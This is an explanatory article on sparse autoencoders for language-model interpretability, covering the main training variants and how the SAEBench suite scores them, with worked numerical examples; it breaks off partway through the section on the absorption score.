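# Tuning sparse autoencoders against SAEBench: what the scores and rankings show

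## What a sparse autoencoder is and why it is hard to grade

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger network, usually a language model, as a sum of a few learned parts. Researchers hope each part will match something a person can recognise, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of a profession. SAEs are used in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain what a neural network computes by studying its internal workings. Researchers have proposed many versions since 2023 and usually compare them on SAEBench, a public suite of tests released in December 2024.

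### Activation vectors and mixed neurons

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. At any point in the stack, the model represents a token as a list of numbers called an activation vector. The vector that matters most for SAEBench is the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as a running sum. It starts as the token's embedding, its initial vector, and each layer takes the sum as input and adds its own output to it. The residual stream has a few hundred dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. In Gemma-2-2B, the small Google model used for most SAEBench results, it has 2,304.

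Reading such a vector one number at a time doesn't work. In the residual stream, there is no reason to expect a single coordinate to mean anything, because, as Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space, adjust the layers to match, and get a model that behaves identically. The neurons inside a layer seem like better candidates, since each applies a nonlinear function to its own number, but they are commonly polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

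The leading explanation is superposition. Under the linear representation hypothesis, a model represents each concept as a direction in activation space, called a feature. A space of 2,304 dimensions has only 2,304 exactly perpendicular directions, but vastly more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any one token, the overlaps cause little interference, and the model can store many more features than it has dimensions. Each neuron then takes part in many features. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed this behaviour in small networks. It treats the match with polysemantic neurons in real networks as its best evidence that the result carries over, and calls the finer geometric findings much less certain.

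Superposition is probably not the only reason neurons respond to more than one concept. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with a single on/off neuron and four equally common inputs, A to D, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens for the other inputs, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron even though nothing is in superposition. Either way, anyone who wants one concept per unit has to look for units other than neurons.

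### The basic autoencoder

An SAE learns its own set of directions. In the basic form, as Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, write it, the network and its training loss take three lines:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E)$$

$$\hat{x} = W_D h + b_D$$

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1$$

Here $x$ is the activation vector. The first line is the encoder, which multiplies $x$ by a weight matrix $W_E$, adds a bias vector $b_E$, and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The result $h$ has one entry for each of the SAE's units, which are called latents. A latent fires on a token when its entry is above zero. The second line is the decoder. Each column of $W_D$ is the direction that one latent adds to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$, in proportion to how strongly the latent fires, and $b_D$ is a constant offset.

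The loss has two terms. The reconstruction error $\|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2$ is the sum of squared differences between the original vector and its reconstruction. The sparsity penalty is $\lambda$, a number the researcher picks, times the sum of the entries of $h$. Training also holds every decoder column at a fixed length. Otherwise, halving every entry of $h$ and doubling every column would halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

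A made-up example with two dimensions and three latents shows the trade-off. The input is $x = (3, 4)$, and the decoder directions are $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. The encoder uses the same three directions, so $W_E x = (3, 4, 5)$. $b_D$ is zero and $\lambda$ is 0.2.

- With encoder biases of $(0, 0, -5)$, the latents come out at $(3, 4, 0)$. The reconstruction is exact, the penalty is 0.2 × 7, and the loss is 1.40.
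- With biases of $(-4, -4, -0.5)$, they come out at $(0, 0, 4.5)$. The reconstruction is $(2.7, 3.6)$, the squared error is 0.25, the penalty is 0.2 × 4.5, and the loss is 1.15.

The second setting scores better overall despite its worse reconstruction, because it uses one latent instead of two. If the model itself uses the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ for some concept, this is the result the researcher wanted.

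Two numbers describe an SAE's size and sparsity. Its dictionary size, or width, is the number of latents it has. Its L0 is the average number of latents that fire on a token, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. The penalty uses the sum of the entries because a plain count has no useful gradient for training. An SAE with about 65,000 latents and an L0 of 80, a typical size for SAEBench, represents the 2,304 numbers in Gemma-2-2B's residual stream with about 80 active latents and sets the rest to zero. Later variants mostly change how the encoder or the loss keeps L0 low.

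When the method works, a latent can closely match a recognisable concept. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons and found a latent for Arabic script in a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fired, and 98% of those on which it fired strongly. The neuron whose activity tracked the latent most closely responded to a mixture of non-English languages. To check that the latent affected the model's output, they used ablation, which meant setting the latent to zero and running the rest of the model. Its predictions of Arabic characters got worse. They say they picked examples that were easy to analyse, but even this latent failed to fire on several instances of the prefix "al-", where a different Arabic latent fired instead.

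### Why there is no obvious grade

In most of machine learning, researchers can tell whether a method works from its loss on held-out data, but an SAE's loss measures only how accurately and sparsely its latents reproduce the activations. Researchers want to know whether the latents match the features that the language model really uses, and no one has a list of those features to check against. Bricken and colleagues spent "quite some time" looking for a single number to guide their work and found nothing satisfactory. One candidate, based on the total information in the SAE and its data, could rank runs with an L0 in the hundreds above sparser ones, and it did not generally agree with their own sense of which latents were interpretable. They instead used several signals, the first of which was whether the latents made sense on inspection.

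That does not scale to hundreds of SAEs, so the field settled on something it could compute, the sparsity-fidelity curve. A researcher trains the same kind of SAE at several levels of sparsity and plots the quality of reconstruction against L0. The comparison has to be at matched L0, because almost any SAE reconstructs better when more latents may fire. One measure of fidelity is the reconstruction error itself, often in the form of explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstruction captures. The other, loss recovered, asks how well the language model still runs on the reconstruction:

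$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's ordinary loss at predicting the next token, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$, and $H_0$ is its loss when a vector of zeros replaces $x$. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one no better than zeros scores 0. If the three losses are 2.5, 2.8 and 10, the score is (10 − 2.8) / (10 − 2.5), or 0.96. The score is this close to 1 partly because the comparison is with a model that has an entire layer's activations set to zero.

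The curve does rule out some useless answers. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that re-describes data along perpendicular axes, reconstructs the activations perfectly, but its L0 is about equal to the number of dimensions, so it falls at the far dense end of the plot.

In theory, an SAE could reconstruct every activation perfectly with only one active latent per token and still explain nothing. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of an SAE with an unlimited number of latents and an L0 of 1. It could give every activation vector its own latent, and no other SAE could beat it anywhere on the sparsity-reconstruction curve. But when a latent fired, the researcher would learn only that a particular activation had occurred, which they already knew. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) briefly makes the same point, noting that the sparsity-reconstruction frontier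 "degenerates in the limit" and that the real aim is to find features that are useful for applications.

The same pressure acts in a milder form on ordinary SAEs, whose dictionaries are too small to memorise the training data. Those that Karvonen and colleagues trained have at most about 65,000 latents for 500 million training tokens. Suppose an SAE has one latent for "starts with S" and another for the word "short". Both should fire whenever "short" appears. If the SAE instead folds the S direction into the "short" latent, it can reconstruct the activation equally well with one latent, so L0 falls. This puts the SAE at a better point on the curve, but its "starts with S" latent no longer fires on "short", an exception that nobody would guess from its other behaviour. Researchers call this absorption, and it occurs in real SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that the curve is "necessary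 but not sufficient". That seems right, because an SAE that reconstructs badly has lost part of what the model computed, but good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that the latents are useful for understanding it. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) also finds that good reconstruction doesn't always come with good latents, using artificial data in which the true features are known.

The other option is to test an SAE on concepts that people can label. A researcher trains a probe, which is a simple linear classifier, to read one such concept from the activations, for instance whether a biography describes a nurse. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain the information in a linearly readable form, and the researcher can then check whether a handful of latents carry it too, or whether ablating those latents removes it. This gives the researcher something closer to a known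 answer. But labels exist for only a small fraction of the concepts in a language model, so most of an SAE's latents are never tested.

### SAEBench

SAEBench puts both kinds of measurement into one package. Adam Karvonen and Can Rager led a team of fifteen that built it within the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars program, a research programme in AI safety. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, released a beta version on 10 December 2024 and version 1.0 the following March, and Karvonen and colleagues published the paper at the machine learning conference ICML in July 2025. The suite has eight scores in four groups:

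| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Concept detection | sparse probing, absorption |
| Interpretability | automated interpretability, with a language model as judge |
| Reconstruction | loss recovered |
| Disentanglement (whether separate concepts sit in separate latents) | unlearning, Spurious Correlation Removal, Targeted Probe Perturbation, RAVEL |

SAEBench was released with more than 200 trained SAEs. They cover seven variants at three dictionary sizes (roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six target levels of L0 from 20 to 640, on two language models, with the same training data in the same order. The team declined to combine the eight scores into one because they thought any weighting would be arbitrary and would hide the trade-offs between them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, calls the suite the de facto standard. Researchers also use it for work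 other than comparing variants. For example, *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) takes all its SAE metrics from it.

SAEBench's makers wanted people to use it to tune training settings as well as to compare finished methods, and tuning is cheap. In the comments on the announcement by Can, Karvonen and colleagues (2024), Karvonen estimated that training six SAEs of 16,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B, one at each of six sparsity levels, costs about one dollar in computing. A researcher can therefore try many ideas and keep whichever scores best. Chanin worries that unless the scores rank SAEs reliably, people will build on changes that only looked better instead of making progress.

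A change in how SAEs are trained can reverse their ranking on SAEBench. In the December 2024 results, the basic ReLU SAEs showed less absorption than newer variants. By March the team had switched to a better recipe for training ReLU SAEs, and these now showed the most absorption of any variant. Karvonen and colleagues believe that the earlier advantage came from the many latents in the old SAEs that never fired. The scores were computed correctly both times. So when a paper reports that its variant beats the others on SAEBench, the variant may find better features, or the gap may come from a different L0, a different dictionary size, a lucky random seed or some accident of training.

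## How the competing variants enforce sparsity

Many SAEBench scores rise or fall with L0, so Karvonen and colleagues advise anyone testing a new variant to train it at several sparsity levels alongside comparable baselines. This is easier with variants that let the researcher choose L0 before training than with those that use a penalty, where the researcher learns the resulting L0 only afterwards.

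All seven variants in SAEBench start from pre-activations, the values that the encoder computes for the latents before any are set to zero. In the notation of the basic autoencoder, these are $W_E x + b_E$. The variants also share the same kind of decoder. Most differ in how they turn pre-activations into the decoder's input or in the sparsity penalty, while Matryoshka changes what the latents have to reconstruct. Researchers have since added other designs, such as the Matching Pursuit SAEs in *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025).

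### Penalising active latents

The basic ReLU SAE keeps every positive pre-activation and relies on its sparsity penalty, known as the L1 penalty, to make most of them zero. The trouble is that the penalty also falls on latents that should be active. Suppose that a single latent with a decoder direction of length 1 is the right explanation of an input, and that the input has strength $a$ along that direction. If the latent fires at $h$, the loss is

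$$(a - h)^2 + \lambda h$$

which is lowest at $h = a - \lambda/2$. In the earlier two-dimensional example, $a$ was 5 and $\lambda$ was 0.2. Firing at 5 reconstructs the input exactly, for a loss of 1.00. Firing at 4.9 leaves a small error but brings the loss down to 0.99, so training favours the wrong value. In this simple case the penalty takes the same amount off every active latent, and weakly active ones lose the largest share.

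Researchers call it shrinkage when training pushes a latent's active values too low. OpenAI's *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* tests for this in trained SAEs by fixing which latents are active on each token and adjusting only their values to get the best reconstruction. In ReLU SAEs the values rise on average, as expected if shrinkage had occurred. In TopK SAEs they move less and in no consistent direction. The adjustment closes only part of the reconstruction gap between the two, so shrinkage can't fully explain why ReLU SAEs reconstruct less well.

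*Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) describes a related fault in ReLU encoders. A single bias affects both whether a latent fires and how strongly, and no value works well for both. Suppose a latent's pre-activation is about 5 when its feature is present and between −1 and 1 when it is absent. ReLU then lets through many small false activations. Lowering the encoder bias by 1 removes them, but it also reduces the correct activations from about 5 to about 4.

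The user of a ReLU SAE sets $\lambda$, the weight on the sparsity penalty. Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, which Karvonen and colleagues cite for their ReLU SAEs, no longer needs decoder columns of fixed length, because its penalty multiplies each latent's value by the length of its decoder column.

P-annealing keeps the ReLU encoder and changes the penalty during training. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues introduced it in 2024, in work on models trained to play chess and Othello. The penalty is $\lambda \sum_i h_i^p$, where $p$ starts at 1, the ordinary L1 penalty, and then falls. As $p$ approaches 0, $h^p$ approaches 1 for any active latent, so the sum approaches the number of active latents. When $p$ is 1, one latent firing at 4 and two latents each firing at 2 both give a sum of 4. When $p$ is 0.5, the single latent gives 2 and the pair gives about 2.83, so the penalty now favours using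 fewer latents. The user has to choose a schedule for $p$ as well as $\lambda$.

Gated SAEs split the two jobs that ReLU combines. Most of the *Jumping Ahead* team had introduced them earlier in 2024. The encoder computes two pre-activations for each latent, a gate and a magnitude:

$$h = \mathbf{1}[\pi_{\text{gate}} > 0] \odot \text{ReLU}(\pi_{\text{mag}})$$

The first factor is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't, and the second gives its strength. The L1 penalty applies only to the gate, so it no longer pulls the strength down. Because the gate is either on or off, it passes back no useful gradient, so Gated SAEs need an additional loss term to train it. Rajamanoharan and colleagues note that when the two halves of the encoder share their weights, the result is equivalent to giving each latent a threshold. The user still sets sparsity through $\lambda$.

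### Keeping the largest activations

TopK drops the sparsity penalty, so the main loss is the reconstruction error and nothing shrinks the active values. On each token, the SAE keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations and sets the rest to zero. The researcher controls L0 by choosing $k$. Makhzani and Frey proposed the rule in 2013, and the OpenAI team applied it to language models at large scale.

Some latents can still drop out of use when selected this way. A latent that never makes the top $k$ contributes nothing to the reconstruction and gets no gradient that could revive it. The OpenAI team found that up to 90% of latents could die this way without countermeasures. They initialized the encoder as the transpose of the decoder and added a second loss, which trains the most active dead latents to reconstruct the error left by the live ones. With both changes, only 7% of the 16 million latents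 in their largest SAE were dead. Later TopK SAEs usually use 512 dead latents for this and multiply the second loss by 1/32.

TopK uses exactly $k$ latents for every token, however much information the token's activation contains. The OpenAI team listed this as a limitation and said they would ideally constrain the average number of latents per token instead.

*BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Leask and Nanda, 2024) applies the TopK rule to a whole training batch. For a batch of $n$ tokens, the SAE keeps the $n \times k$ largest pre-activations, regardless of which tokens they belong to. SAEBench trains on batches of 2,048 tokens, so with $k = 80$ the SAE keeps 163,840 pre-activations per batch. In one of the SAEs that Bussmann and colleagues trained, some tokens had a single active latent and others had more than 80. The tokens with the fewest included the marker at the start of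 each text, which carries little information.

During training, then, whether a latent fires on a token depends on the other tokens in the batch. That would be awkward when someone later runs the SAE on a single sentence. At inference, Bussmann and colleagues therefore replace the rule with one fixed threshold, the smallest surviving activation in a batch, averaged over many batches:

$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_X\left[\min\{z_{ij}(X) \mid z_{ij}(X) > 0\}\right]$$

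Here $z_{ij}(X)$ is the value of latent $j$ on token $i$ in batch $X$, after the batch rule has set the values it doesn't keep to zero. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses this recipe for every SAE in its experiments. With this recipe, L0 equals $k$ exactly only during training. Afterwards it depends on how many pre-activations exceed $\theta$, and text that differs from the training data may produce a different average L0.

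### Learning a threshold for each latent

JumpReLU also uses thresholds, but it has a separate one for every latent and learns them during training. A pre-activation $z$ passes through unchanged if it exceeds the latent's threshold $\theta$ and becomes zero otherwise. This deals with the false alarms in the earlier example, since a threshold of 1 removes them and leaves the correct 5 alone. The loss penalises the number of active latents directly:

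$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_0$$

The difficulty is training the thresholds. For nearly any given input, a tiny change in $\theta$ doesn't switch any latent on or off, so the loss stays the same and its gradient is zero. Rajamanoharan and colleagues noticed that the average loss over many inputs does change smoothly, because a small rise in the threshold cuts off the few inputs that lie just above it. They derived the gradient of that average for latent $i$:

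$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[\mathcal{L}]}{\partial \theta_i} = \left(\mathbb{E}[I_i \mid \pi_i = \theta_i] - \lambda\right) p_i(\theta_i), \qquad I_i = 2\theta_i\, d_i \cdot (x - \hat{x})$$

In this formula, $\pi_i$ is the latent's pre-activation, $d_i$ is its decoder direction, and $p_i(\theta_i)$ measures how densely its pre-activations fall around the threshold $\theta_i$. $I_i$ is the reconstruction that would be lost by cutting off the borderline cases, and $\lambda$ is the penalty that would be avoided. The threshold rises if $\lambda$ is larger than $I_i$ and stops moving when the two are equal.

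Training estimates this gradient from the pre-activations that fall within a narrow window around each threshold. The user also sets the window's width. Too narrow a window contains too few examples and makes the estimate noisy, while too wide a window makes it biased. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that 0.001 worked across several models and layers, on activations scaled to a standard size. The penalty on the count adjusts only the thresholds, so the encoder and decoder weights train purely for reconstruction, as in TopK, and the active values don't shrink.

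Users can't set the L0 of a JumpReLU SAE directly. To compare variants at L0s of 16, 32 and 64, Bussmann and colleagues needed JumpReLU penalties ($\lambda$) of 0.004, 0.0018 and 0.0008 on GPT-2 Small, and 0.02, 0.005 and 0.001 on Gemma-2-2B. Doubling L0 therefore meant dividing $\lambda$ by a little over 2 on GPT-2 Small and by 4 or 5 on Gemma-2-2B, so a researcher who moves to a new model has to search for $\lambda$ again. They also point out that *Jumping Ahead* compared whichever SAEs in a sweep came closest to the intended sparsity, so the SAEs it compared had noticeably different L0s.

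SAEs with the same L0 can still differ in how often individual latents fire, because L0 is an average. Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that TopK and JumpReLU SAEs had more latents firing on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did. These high-frequency latents made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of about 131,000, but 50 of them would account for at least 5 of the L0.

### The same numbers under each rule

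A made-up case with four latents and two tokens shows how the rules come apart. The encoder has produced these eight pre-activations:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | −0.5 |
| Token 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −1.0 | 1.5 |

Take $k = 2$ for TopK and BatchTopK, and suppose that a JumpReLU SAE has learned thresholds of 0.2, 0.5, 2.5 and 1.0 for A to D. The active latents are then:

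| Rule | Token 1 | Token 2 | Average active |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A, B, C | A, B, D | 3 |
| TopK | A, B | B, D | 2 |
| BatchTopK | A, B, C | D | 2 |
| JumpReLU | A, B | A, B, D | 2.5 |

TopK keeps two values per token, so it drops C at 2.0 on the first token but keeps B at 0.6 on the second. BatchTopK keeps the four largest of the eight values (5.0, 3.0, 2.0 and 1.5), three of which are on the first token. JumpReLU compares each value only with its own latent's threshold, so it drops C at 2.0 on the first token but keeps A at 0.3 on the second. That makes sense if small values of A are informative and middling values of C are mostly noise.

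The researcher did not set JumpReLU's average of 2.5 directly. To lower it to 2, they would have to raise $\lambda$, retrain, and check whether the new thresholds cut off exactly one more activation.

The smallest activation that BatchTopK keeps in this batch is 1.5. If the average of this minimum over many batches were 1.4, the SAE would use 1.4 as its threshold at inference and keep the same activations for these two tokens. But on a text made up entirely of tokens like the first, its L0 would be 3, even though the researcher set $k$ to 2.

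### Matryoshka and the order of latents

The changes so far concern how an SAE reaches a low L0 without losing too much of the activation, but none removes the incentive for absorption, where a specific latent takes over cases from a general one. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) describes two other distortions with the same cause. In feature splitting, an SAE replaces a general latent, say for punctuation, with separate ones for commas, full stops and question marks, so no latent responds to punctuation in general. In feature composition, it merges independent concepts, so that "red" and "triangle" become one latent for red triangles. Each of the three distortions lets the SAE use one fewer active latent, and a larger dictionary has more room for all of them.

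A Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, puts its latents in a fixed order and trains several dictionaries inside one. The smallest consists of the first $m_1$ latents, the next of the first $m_2$, and so on up to the full dictionary. Each of these prefixes has to reconstruct the activation without help from any later latent, and the loss adds up their errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \left\|x - \left(f(x)_{0:m} W^{\text{dec}}_{0:m} + b^{\text{dec}}\right)\right\|_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

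$\mathcal{M}$ is the set of prefix widths, $f(x)_{0:m}$ contains the values of the first $m$ latents, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$ is the second loss that TopK uses for dead latents. For a dictionary of 65,536 latents, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536.

The Matryoshka SAE in SAEBench chooses its active latents by the BatchTopK rule. It applies the rule once to the whole dictionary, then computes each prefix's reconstruction from the active latents in that prefix. The user therefore sets L0 through $k$, as in BatchTopK, which is a Matryoshka SAE with one prefix. The active latents are concentrated at the front of the dictionary. In a Matryoshka SAE with 36,864 latents and an L0 of 32, an average of 22 active latents came from the first 2,304, a sixteenth of the dictionary.

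The earlier absorption example, with latents for "starts with S" and "short", shows why the nested loss should protect general latents. Suppose the activation for "short" is the sum of two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for the letter and one for the word. In an ordinary SAE, absorption lets one latent fire instead of two without adding reconstruction error.

Now suppose there are two prefixes, and the first contains the S latent but not the "short" latent. If the S latent fires, the first prefix misses only the word's direction, and its squared error is 1. If the S latent doesn't fire, the prefix misses both directions, and its error is 2. The full dictionary can reconstruct the activation perfectly in both cases, so absorption adds 1 to the total loss.

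That penalizes absorption but doesn't rule it out, because the latent it saves could still reduce the error somewhere else. The loss also discourages absorption only when one latent is inside a prefix and the other is outside it. If the S latent and the "short" latent are both between positions 30,721 and 65,536, the only reconstruction that includes either one includes both, so the original incentive for absorption remains.

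Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree, where a specific feature appears only with its general parent. They gave the SAEs 20 latents, as many as there were features. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, the parent's latent did not activate when one of its children appeared. The Matryoshka SAE recovered parents and children separately. They built this data to bring out absorption, so the experiment shows that the mechanism can work but not how much it helps on a real model.

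In a small language model trained on children's stories, an SAE with 300 latents had one that fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the name "Lily". In an ordinary SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents and the same average sparsity had both a latent for "Lily" and a general one that also fired on the name.

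The best evidence for the explanation comes from runs on Gemma-2-2B with a weakened nested loss. One version gave the smaller prefixes less weight than the full dictionary. It matched BatchTopK on the language model's loss, which the equally weighted version did not do in these shorter runs, but absorption got worse. Using three prefixes instead of five had a similar effect. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further, but the language model performed noticeably worse on the reconstructions, and the latents scored lower on automated interpretability. The number of prefixes and their weights therefore trade reconstruction against keeping general latents intact. Five prefixes also made training take about 50% longer.

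In another version, Bussmann and colleagues stopped the errors of larger prefixes from influencing the earlier latents. Absorption improved at low L0, but several other scores fell, so the early latents seem to benefit from being trained with the later ones. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) also points out that the nested loss doesn't guarantee finding the same useful features in different training runs or at different sparsity levels.

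### Sampling the prefix widths

With fixed prefixes, the boundaries between groups are arbitrary, and latents in the same group are not protected from each other. Bussmann and colleagues also tried drawing new prefix widths at each training step, from a distribution that favours short prefixes. The results were close to those with fixed widths but slightly worse on sparse probing and Spurious Correlation Removal, so they kept the widths fixed.

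Chanin used a later form of random sampling for some of the SAEs in his 2026 audit of SAEBench. At each step, training draws $n$ widths according to

$$\log(w_i) \sim \text{Uniform}(\log w_{\min}, \log w_{\max})$$

with $w_{\min} = 64$ and $w_{\max} = 32{,}768$, the size of the full dictionary. It removes duplicates, sorts the widths, and always adds the full dictionary as the last prefix. His reasoning is that going from 64 latents to 128 changes an SAE's capacity as much as going from 16,384 to 32,768. There are nine doublings between 64 and 32,768, and under this rule each of them gets a ninth of the draws. If training drew widths uniformly, half would fall in the last doubling and about 0.2% in the first. The user chooses $n$, and a larger $n$ covers more widths per step but makes training slower.

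To Chanin's knowledge, Google DeepMind used the same scheme for the Matryoshka SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, its public collection of SAEs. Elsewhere in the audit, he trained Matryoshka SAEs with three fixed prefixes. "Matryoshka" in a table of results can therefore mean five fixed prefixes, three fixed prefixes or a new random set at every step. The runs on Gemma-2-2B show that such choices can change the scores.

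### Which variants set L0 directly

Four of the seven variants get their sparsity from a penalty, and three from a count that the user chooses.

| Variant | What limits the active latents | Main settings | Control of L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | L1 penalty on values | $\lambda$ | by tuning |
| P-anneal | penalty that moves from L1 towards a count | $\lambda$, schedule for $p$ | by tuning |
| Gated | L1 penalty on a separate gate | $\lambda$ | by tuning |
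| JumpReLU | learned thresholds, penalty on the count | $\lambda$, window width | by tuning |
| TopK | the $k$ largest per token | $k$ | direct, exact on every token |
| BatchTopK | the $k \times$ batch size largest per batch | $k$ | direct, on average |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | as BatchTopK | $k$, prefix widths and weights | direct, on average |

Karvonen and colleagues aimed for the same six L0 values with every variant, but they note that variants trained with a penalty may not hit them exactly. A comparison "at L0 80" may therefore compare a TopK SAE at 80 with a JumpReLU SAE somewhat above or below 80. The OpenAI team had the same problem when comparing TopK with other variants at an L0 of 128. They interpolated linearly between the nearest SAEs they had, on logarithmic axes. This is reasonable when scores change smoothly with L0, but it gives an estimate rather than the measured score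 of a trained SAE.

Swapping in a different rule after training can also change L0. The OpenAI team found that a TopK SAE still works with a $k$ slightly above the one it trained with, but that its reconstructions get substantially worse beyond that. Training on two values of $k$ at once mostly prevented this, but made reconstruction slightly worse at the original $k$. With ReLU SAEs, training with a weak penalty and keeping only the largest activations afterwards sometimes worked better than reaching the same L0 with a strong penalty. So when a ReLU SAE does badly at a low L0, the strong penalty used to reach that L0 may be part of the reason.

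## How SAEBench turns an autoencoder into scores

SAEBench runs a finished SAE over fixed sets of text. Some scores use both the encoder and the decoder, while others use only the encoder, so changing the decoder doesn't affect them. Chanin confirmed this by shuffling a decoder, which left three of the scores unchanged within noise.

The SAEBench paper describes eight scores. The *SAE Bench* page on PyPI, a public index of Python packages, covers the current software and lists a ninth score called sae-probes. The paper's evaluations skip the special tokens that mark the start, end and padding of a text, because some published SAEs were never trained on them.

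### Scores that use only the encoder

Sparse probing tests whether one latent, or a handful, is enough to detect a concept that people have labelled, such as whether a text is in French. SAEBench runs the encoder on every token and averages each latent's activation over each text. It keeps the $k$ latents whose averages differ most between French and non-French texts, then trains a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on those $k$ averages alone. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts.

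The selection rule picks the latents with the largest raw differences in average activation. If latent A averages 3.0 on French and 1.5 on everything else, and latent B averages 1.0 on French and 0 elsewhere, the rule picks A, even though B fires only on French. Karvonen and colleagues chose this rule because earlier work on probing neurons had found it about as good as more complicated ones.

The 35 tasks come from five datasets:

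- Bias in Bios, a set of professional biographies, where the classifier identifies the person's profession
- Amazon reviews, for the product category and for whether the review is positive
- Europarl, for the language of a document
- GitHub code, for the programming language
- AG News, for the topic of a news article

Each task has 4,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, each cut to 128 tokens. For GitHub, SAEBench drops the first 150 characters of each file, a rough way to avoid licence notices.

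The main adjustable setting is $k$. SAEBench computes the score at $k = 1$, 2 and 5, and the paper focuses on $k = 1$ because people interpreting an SAE would like one latent per concept. When Chanin evaluated a public JumpReLU SAE with about 65,000 latents, its average accuracy was 0.722 at $k = 1$ and 0.852 at $k = 5$, so a sparse-probing score is hard to interpret without its $k$. A baseline classifier that uses single coordinates of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream instead of latents scores 0.65.

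The newer score, sae-probes, runs the same kind of test on 113 datasets. It comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), which tested SAEs on harder versions of probing, such as tasks with little data or wrong labels. The classifier has an L1 penalty on its weights, and the software picks the penalty's strength by cross-validation, trying several values and keeping the one that predicts best on a held-back part of the training data. The score therefore depends less on a probe setting fixed in advance, and averaging over more tasks makes it less sensitive to any one of them.

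The user still chooses $k$ and one of three data settings. *SAE Probes Benchmark*, the PyPI page for the package that computes this score, recommends the "normal" setting over "scarcity" and "imbalance" for ordinary benchmarking, and its example uses $k$ values of 1 and 16. The output includes accuracy, F1 (which combines the share of positive cases that the classifier finds with the share of its positive answers that are correct) and AUC (the chance that it ranks a random positive example above a random negative one). On Chanin's JumpReLU SAE, sae-probes gave an accuracy of 0.800 at $k = 5$, compared with 0.852 for the older score. Because both scores are for the same SAE, the gap comes from the tasks and the classifier.

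Automated interpretability needs no labelled concepts. SAEBench randomly selects 1,000 latents that are not dead and runs the encoder on 2 million tokens of The Pile, a large public text collection. For each latent, it collects 128-token passages in which the latent fires, including the strongest cases, and marks the tokens it fires on. A language model, gpt-4o-mini by default, reads these passages and writes a short description of the latent.

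A second call to the model tests the description. The model gets 14 unmarked passages in random order and predicts which of them would activate the latent. Two are top activations, two come from a sample weighted towards strong activations, and ten are random. The score is the accuracy of these predictions, averaged over latents. Most latents fire rarely, so the ten random passages usually won't activate the one being tested. A judge that always answered "no" would then get 10 of 14 right, or 0.71. That makes 0.71 a more useful baseline than zero for the 0.839 that Chanin's JumpReLU SAE averaged.

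For this score, the user can choose the judge model, its prompts, the number of latents and the amount of text. The random choice of latents also affects the score, because two runs on the same SAE grade different latents unless the user fixes the selection. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models' judgements correlated with human ones on this kind of task.

### Absorption

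The absorption score covers only one family of concepts, the first letters of words. Its data is the language model's vocabulary, restricted to tokens made up of English letters, with or without a leading space. SAEBench uses 80% of these tokens for training and the rest for testing. For each letter, it trains a logistic-regression probe on the residual stream and treats the probe's direction $p$ as the true direction for that letter's concept, such as "starts with S".

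It then uses sparse probing to find the main latents for that letter. The best single latent always counts. A second also counts if adding it raises the F1 by more than 0.03, and so on up to ten. This allows for harmless splitting, such as one latent for capital S and another for lower-case s.

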